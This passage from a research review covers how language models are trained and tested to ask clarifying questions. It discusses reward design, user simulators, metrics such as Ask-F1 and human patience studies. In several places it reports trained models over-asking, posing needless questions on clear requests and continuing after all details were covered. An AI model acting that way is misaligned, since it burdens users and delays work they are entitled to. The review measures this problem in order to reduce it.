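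DialogGRPO maps out possible conversations before training begins. At each point, a strong model that can see the missing details suggests several questions, and a simulated user answers them. The method scores each question by the details it reveals and by how well the conversations that follow it turn out. A question that reveals nothing counts as a wasted turn. Because the replies already exist, the developer doesn't have to run a simulated user during training, which would be slow and expensive.

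The trained model, Qwen3.5-27B, obtained missing information on more than 88% of the vague requests. Zhang, Bao and colleagues report that it did not ask too many questions when requests were complete and that, without further training, it also did better on AmbigQA and on a set of travel and restaurant bookings. The vague requests may have been easier to recognise than real ones, since few people would ask for help to "work on" an article without saying more.

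### What training can spoil

The most obvious danger is over-asking. Zhao and colleagues tested their AskBench models on IN3, a set of mostly vague instructions. The version trained on missing details asked about 94% of the vague tasks, up from 65%, but it answered only 62.5% of the clear ones directly, down from 100%. The percentages suggest that the test included just eight clear tasks, so the drop may represent only three needless questions. The problem is clearer in the version trained on false claims. In 46% of conversations on the kind of task it was trained on, it asked something after it had dealt with everything on the checklist.

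The training may have caused this. Every training request had something missing or wrong, so the model was never trained on clear ones. The published reward rule also treats any answer before the last turn as premature, and it doesn't reduce the credit for asking about the same point twice. A developer can avoid both problems by including plenty of clear requests and rewarding the model for stopping once it has enough information.

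A model can also overfit to the simulated user it trains with. When Andukuri and colleagues replaced the model that had played the user in training, STaR-GATE's win rate fell from 72% to 65% with one substitute and 62% with another. They suggest training with several simulators. Zhang, Knox and Choi tested with a different simulator from the one used in training, which at least makes the problem easier to notice.

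A poor user simulator can also make the reward unreliable. CIGAsk did almost as well when Qwen2.5-7B played the user instead of GPT-4o, but with the 3B version its F1 fell to 0.677 and its ask rate on unclear requests fell to 46%. Li and colleagues read the simulators' replies for eight unclear requests and found that the 7B model's replies matched what the user meant in all eight cases, but the 3B model's matched in only one. For example, when asked which expense the user meant, the 3B model answered research and development instead of selling and administrative costs. A good question then earns no reward, because the reply points to the wrong answer. Reading a few dozen simulated replies before training is a quick way to catch this.

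ACT and CIGAsk also depend on ambiguity labels, which contain the annotators' mistakes. Chen and colleagues call this their biggest limitation, since wrong labels train the model to ask needless questions. Even a correct label shows only that a request has several readings, not that asking about it is worth the user's time. The Rochester example in OpenAI's guidance is ambiguous, but a model should answer it anyway. Double-turn preferences and CollabLLM don't need these labels because they evaluate a question by what it achieves.

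The ambiguities people notice may also differ from those that make a particular model's answers vary. Zhang, Knox and Choi built some of their example questions from readings that annotators found and others from the different answers Llama 2 gave when they ran it repeatedly. After double-turn training, Llama 2 scored 25.9 with the annotators' examples, 28.3 with its own and 32.8 with both. Llama 3 and Gemma gained much less from Llama 2's examples, so it may be worth generating new examples for each model.

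Finally, a model may not transfer what it has learned to a new field. Li and colleagues retrained CIGAsk separately for each of their three main datasets. When they gave general trivia to the model trained on PACIFIC, it asked for clarification on 5.6% of questions from one collection and 9.4% of those from NQ Open. AmbigQA draws its questions from NQ Open, and its annotators found more than half of them ambiguous. The model may therefore have missed most of the ambiguity there, although Li and colleagues take the low rates as a sign of restraint.

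CollabLLM reports a more encouraging result. Wu and colleagues trained a version on programming tasks and then tested it on AbgCoQA. It asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. Its *d′*, which measures how well a model separates the two kinds, rose from about 0.3 to 0.7, so the model had become more selective as well as asking more often. If the print shop trains its assistant on orders, it should also test the assistant on complaints before letting it handle them.

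## Measuring whether the questions help

A developer who has prompted or trained a model to ask clarifying questions needs to know whether the questions improve the results enough to justify interrupting the user. This takes several measures, because a model can do well on any one of them and still be bad at asking questions.

| Measure | What it tells the developer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
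| Ask rate on unclear requests | How often the model asks when it may need to | A model that always asks scores 100% |
| Ask rate on clear requests | How often it asks needlessly | A model that never asks scores a perfect 0% |
| Selectivity | Whether it asks more about unclear requests than clear ones | It ignores how common unclear requests are and how good the questions are |
| Final accuracy | Whether users get what they wanted | It can rise for reasons unrelated to the questions |
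| Gain per question | How much each question improves the results | A model can score well by asking one useful question and missing many others |
| Turns used | How long the conversation takes | A short conversation may mean that the model guessed |
| User's effort | How much time and thought the questions take | People may find a question easy and still answer it wrongly |

To calculate the gain per question, the developer runs the same requests twice, once with questions allowed and once without. If the print shop's assistant gets 70 of 100 orders right without questions and 82 when it asks 40 questions in total, each question adds 0.3 correct orders on average. Later questions may add much less than the first few, as they did for the agents that Pu and colleagues tested.

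### How many of the questions were necessary

Selectivity can look good even when most of a model's questions are needless, as with the model that Li and colleagues trained on questions about company accounts. Its selectivity was 61 points, but out of 1,000 requests like theirs:

- 160 are unclear, and the model asks about 87.3% of them, or roughly 140.
- 840 are clear, and the model asks about 26% of them, or roughly 218.
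- It asks about 358 requests in total, of which only 140, or 39%, needed a question.

In general, if *u* is the share of requests that are unclear, and *H* and *F* are again the ask rates on unclear and clear requests, then

$$\text{share of questions that were needed} = \frac{uH}{uH + (1-u)F}$$

The same model would look very different in a service with another mix of requests.

| Unclear requests | Requests it asks about, per 1,000 | Share that needed a question | Selectivity |
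|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 291 | 15% | 61 points |
| 16% | 358 | 39% | 61 points |
| 50% | 567 | 77% | 61 points |

Many tests use equal numbers of clear and unclear requests, which makes a model's questions look more useful than they would be in a service where most requests are clear. Developers should therefore estimate the share of unclear requests from real conversations. If 16% are unclear, at least four in five of this model's questions would be necessary only if it asked about no more than 4% of the clear requests.

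Some tests of agents combine the two kinds of error into one score. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses *Ask-F1*, which combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that were relevant, with recall, the share of the missing facts that they uncovered:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a task lacks three facts. An agent that asks four questions, two of which each uncover one of the facts, has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.67 and an Ask-F1 of 0.57. An agent that asks fifty questions, three of which each uncover a different fact, has an Ask-F1 of only 0.11.

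*FDE-Bench* (2026) gives agents incomplete business requests. It uses Ask-F1 too, and also reports how much the agent covers in its first message, how soon it asks about the rest and how many questions match no requirement. Its recall counts any question that could have drawn out a requirement, even if the customer didn't mention that requirement or the agent ignored the reply, so an agent can have a high Ask-F1 and still deliver the wrong thing.

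### Whether the model finds out what the user wants

A model may fail a task because it misunderstood the request or because it couldn't do the work. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, tested only the first. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which someone makes a series of decisions without seeing everything that matters, here what the user wants.) The Stanford team's test works like this:

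1. The researchers take a complete task. It may be buying a particular product on Amazon, producing a professional document, or doing a computing job by typing commands.
2. A language model rewrites the task as an abstract, a moderate and a concrete request. For a toy excavator, the abstract request was "I need something to keep him busy". The concrete one described a small child who loves construction vehicles and gets bored with quiet toys.
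3. The model under test questions a simulated user for up to 15 turns and stops when it thinks it knows enough.
4. After each turn, in a separate conversation, the model ranks 15 candidate tasks, of which one is the real task and the others are similar. Guessing would put the right one first 6.7% of the time.

The table shows how often the right task came first when the model stopped, averaged over 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and five sizes of Qwen3.5.

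| Kind of task | Abstract request | Moderate request | Concrete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 22% | 24% | 28% |
| Professional work | 28% | 39% | 88% |
| Computing | 32% | 42% | 78% |

The models did badly on abstract requests even though the system prompt told them to keep asking until they were confident. The shopping task remained hard even with concrete requests, perhaps because the other 14 candidates were real products from the same Amazon search and several could fit the description.

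All 14 models scored between 81% and 88% on a shopping task with complete information, but they differed greatly in how well they worked out what a vague shopper wanted. Their ability to do the task therefore didn't explain that difference.

The number of turns didn't explain the results either. On abstract requests, GPT-5.4 stopped after about one or two turns in all three task types, while Qwen3.5-9B usually took six to nine. In shopping, GPT-5.4 found the right product 13% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B 16%, while the best model, Qwen3.5-35B, found it 54% of the time.

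Dai and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on shopping conversations, either by having it imitate successful ones or by reinforcement learning. They tested it on about 300 abstract requests. "Confident" here means the model's remaining uncertainty was below the median.

| | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right product | 15% | 20% | 24% |
| Confident and right | 11% | 9% | 17% |
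| Confident and wrong | 53% | 31% | 19% |
| Drop in uncertainty (1 = all of it) | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The untrained model reduced its uncertainty the most, but it usually became confident about the wrong product. A developer who chose among the three models by this kind of information gain would have picked the worst one.

### People as questioners

Dai and colleagues had 50 people question the simulated shopper, one session each. The shopper started with a concrete request for one of five products. People ranked the right product first 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model, GLM-5.1, and about 25% for the median model.

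With 50 sessions, the figure for people could be anywhere from 34% to 62%. Their lead over GLM-5.1 could therefore be chance, though their lead over the typical model probably isn't. The results also depend heavily on the product. People found the right antacid in 67% of sessions, and no model did so in more than 39%. With dog treats, 13 of the 14 models did better than people.

Dai and colleagues then gave the models the transcripts of people's conversations and had them pick the product. The median model's accuracy rose from about 25% to 49.5%, and eight models did better than the people who had asked the questions. The models could evidently work out the answer from a good conversation, so they were probably weak at asking questions. But this experiment can't show whether people asked better questions or just more of them.

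Training didn't clearly close the gap. On the same five products, Qwen3.5-9B scored 26.6% with no training, 22.5% after imitation and 27.5% after reinforcement learning. All the models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so they might have asked better questions with more reasoning.

Dai and colleagues also report a combined score:

$$\text{score} = 1.5 \times \text{rank} - 0.02 \times \text{turns}$$

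Here *rank* runs from 1, when the right task comes first, to 0, when it comes last. Moving the right task up one place adds about 0.107 points, as much as five turns subtract. Any score that combines accuracy with effort must set how much effort a gain in accuracy is worth, and a customer in a hurry might choose a very different value.

People were more accurate than all 14 models, but their published scores are lower. However, people's score for dog treats is lower than the formula allows at their level of accuracy, so their scores seem to be on a different scale.

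### Simulated users and real ones

After building their simulated shopper, Dai and colleagues compared it with real people. Each person chose a product they had bought on Amazon, and one of three models questioned them about it, with 25 people per model. The models also questioned simulated users about the same products. The table shows how often each model identified the right product. The figures for Qwen3.5-9B are calculated from the averages.

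| Model asking | With people | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43% | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | about 29% | about 42% |
| *Average* | *41%* | *42%* |

The averages for people and simulated users almost match because the differences for individual models cancel out. GPT-5.4 did best with people and worst with simulated users. Dai and colleagues take the close averages as support for their simulator. With so few people per model, GPT-5.4's reversal could be chance, and the close averages are weak evidence that the simulator is realistic.

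GPT-5.4 also took 10 to 12 turns in this comparison, far more than in the main test, so the two set-ups must have differed. And everyone had a particular product in mind, so it can't test how the simulator handles abstract requests, on which the models did worst.

The simulator's design affected the scores too. After each turn, another model rewrote the simulated user's goal to make it clearer. Without this step, GPT-5.4 finished in about 8 turns instead of 10, and all three models got higher combined scores.

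A much larger comparison found that simulated users are often too helpful. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the customer service agent. They also had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

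A simulated customer may open with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a person is more likely to say that they need help with a return and give a first name. If the customer volunteers everything, an agent that seldom asks questions will still do well. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and it was polite about three times as often. In a small trial, a prompt based on these findings made GPT-5-mini more like people in some ways but less like them overall.

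Zhou and colleagues also asked participants whether their task had succeeded. Participants said it had in 71% of the conversations that the automatic check had marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those marked as successes. They were playing a role and may have missed some errors in the company's records, but the disagreement is still a reason for developers to read some of the conversations behind an accuracy figure.

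Changing the simulator can affect the measured success rate as much as changing the agent. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o succeeded in 67% of retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 76% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. With human customers from the United States, GPT-4o succeeded 51% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results also predicted success less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

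Simulators are still useful for comparing many prompts cheaply. Zhou and colleagues recommend then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people, to see whether the same agent still performs best.

### Vague, contradictory and unwilling users

Including users who reply badly also makes a test more realistic. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 1,020 unclear requests with a clarifying question. A language model then wrote six kinds of reply to each question, producing 6,120 conversations. The model under test reads each conversation and chooses whether to ask again or answer.

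The model should answer if the user has replied precisely or refused to say more, and otherwise it should usually ask again. The table shows the percentage of right choices for four of the ten models.

| User's reply | Right choice | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Answer | 69 | 49 | 37 | 94 |
| Refuses to clarify | Answer | 41 | 15 | 36 | 60 |
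| Vague | Ask | 82 | 96 | 95 | 68 |
| Off the subject | Ask | 89 | 95 | 96 | 79 |
| Contradictory | Ask | 82 | 97 | 92 | 73 |
| Factually wrong | Ask | 70 | 84 | 94 | 75 |
| *Average* | | *72* | *72* | *75* | *75* |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B have the same average but make different mistakes. Claude kept questioning most users who had given a precise reply, while Qwen more often accepted a vague one. A model that always asked again would average 67%, because four of the six replies call for another question. Two of the ten models, o3 and Qwen2.5-7B, scored below that.

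Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too soon, especially later in a conversation. Their figures support this for some models, but later in the conversation Gemini and Claude more often waited too long to answer. Accuracy also falls less over the conversation than it appears to. GPT-4.1's accuracy appears to drop from 78% on the first turn to 57% on the second, but the table gives 72% for the second. The lower figure seems to count a second choice as correct only if the first was also right, since 0.78 × 0.72 is about 0.56. The same calculation fits all ten models.

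Luo and colleagues also built ClarifyAgent, which identifies the type of user and keeps a list of missing and conflicting details before it decides. With Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the average from 58% to 88%. However, its six user types are the same ones Luo and colleagues used to write the replies, and real users won't always fit them.

### How many questions people will answer

The best evidence on people's patience with clarifying questions comes from older studies of product search. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, showed paid volunteers an Amazon product, hid it and asked yes/no questions until the volunteers found it or gave up. The system replaced one group's wrong answers with the correct ones and used the other group's answers as given.

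| | System used correct replies | System used people's replies |
|---|---|---|
| People | 53 | 48 |
| Questions answered per product, average | 11.4 | 21 |
| Questions answered per product, median | 7 | 14 |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

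People took about seven seconds on average to answer a question. They seem to have tolerated quite a few questions while these were useful, and to have lost patience when the system got confused. But these volunteers were being paid and had nothing else to do, so a print shop's customers would probably give up sooner.

People also said they would tolerate fewer questions than they had answered. In the first group, about half named a limit of 6 to 10. In a similar study, *Learning to Ask* (2024), 26 people answered an average of 9 questions per product but said they were willing to answer about 6. In *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020), 71% of 21 people were willing to answer 10 to 20. The groups were small and their results differed widely, so no one limit is safe to copy.

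According to *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024), search engine users were less satisfied with clarifying questions that offered only two possible answers. Offering three answers worked best in one dataset, and offering five worked best in another.

In Zou and colleagues' second group, 78% of replies were correct, 10% were unsure, and 12% were wrong, contradicting the product's description. Wrong replies make a question less valuable. In the earlier example, where a right result was worth 10 points and guessing 7, asking is now worth 0.78 × 10 + 0.10 × 7 + 0.12 × 0 = 8.5 points if the model trusts every reply, so the question adds 1.5 points instead of 3.

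The print shop can measure its own customers' patience by randomly assigning half of them an assistant that asks clarifying questions and the other half one that states its assumptions. It can then compare how many orders each group completes, how long they take and how many the shop has to reprint.

### Whether people still check the answer

Satisfaction is a poor substitute for these figures, because people may like being asked and then check the answer less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half of the people first answered two clarifying questions about each decision. Two of each person's three recommendations broke a requirement that was still on the screen.

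| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Only 17% of the people who answered questions considered it extra effort. They also asked for fewer changes to suit their preferences, as intended. But they accepted more faulty recommendations as well as more correct ones. Both acceptance rates rose by similar amounts, so the questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any recommendation, rather than worse at telling good ones from bad.

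People were most likely to miss a fault in something the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of these recommendations, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one that suited their reply but would arrive a week too late. The recommendation also matched their stated preference, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from that of getting what they said they wanted. Nobody had to use the lock they accepted, and people may check more carefully when they do.

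Zheng and colleagues suggest that the assistant itself should check these parts of its answer more thoroughly. At the print shop, a customer who has just chosen matt paper may not notice that the proof is the wrong size. The developer can test for this by putting a few deliberate mistakes into practice orders and comparing how many testers catch them with and without the questions.
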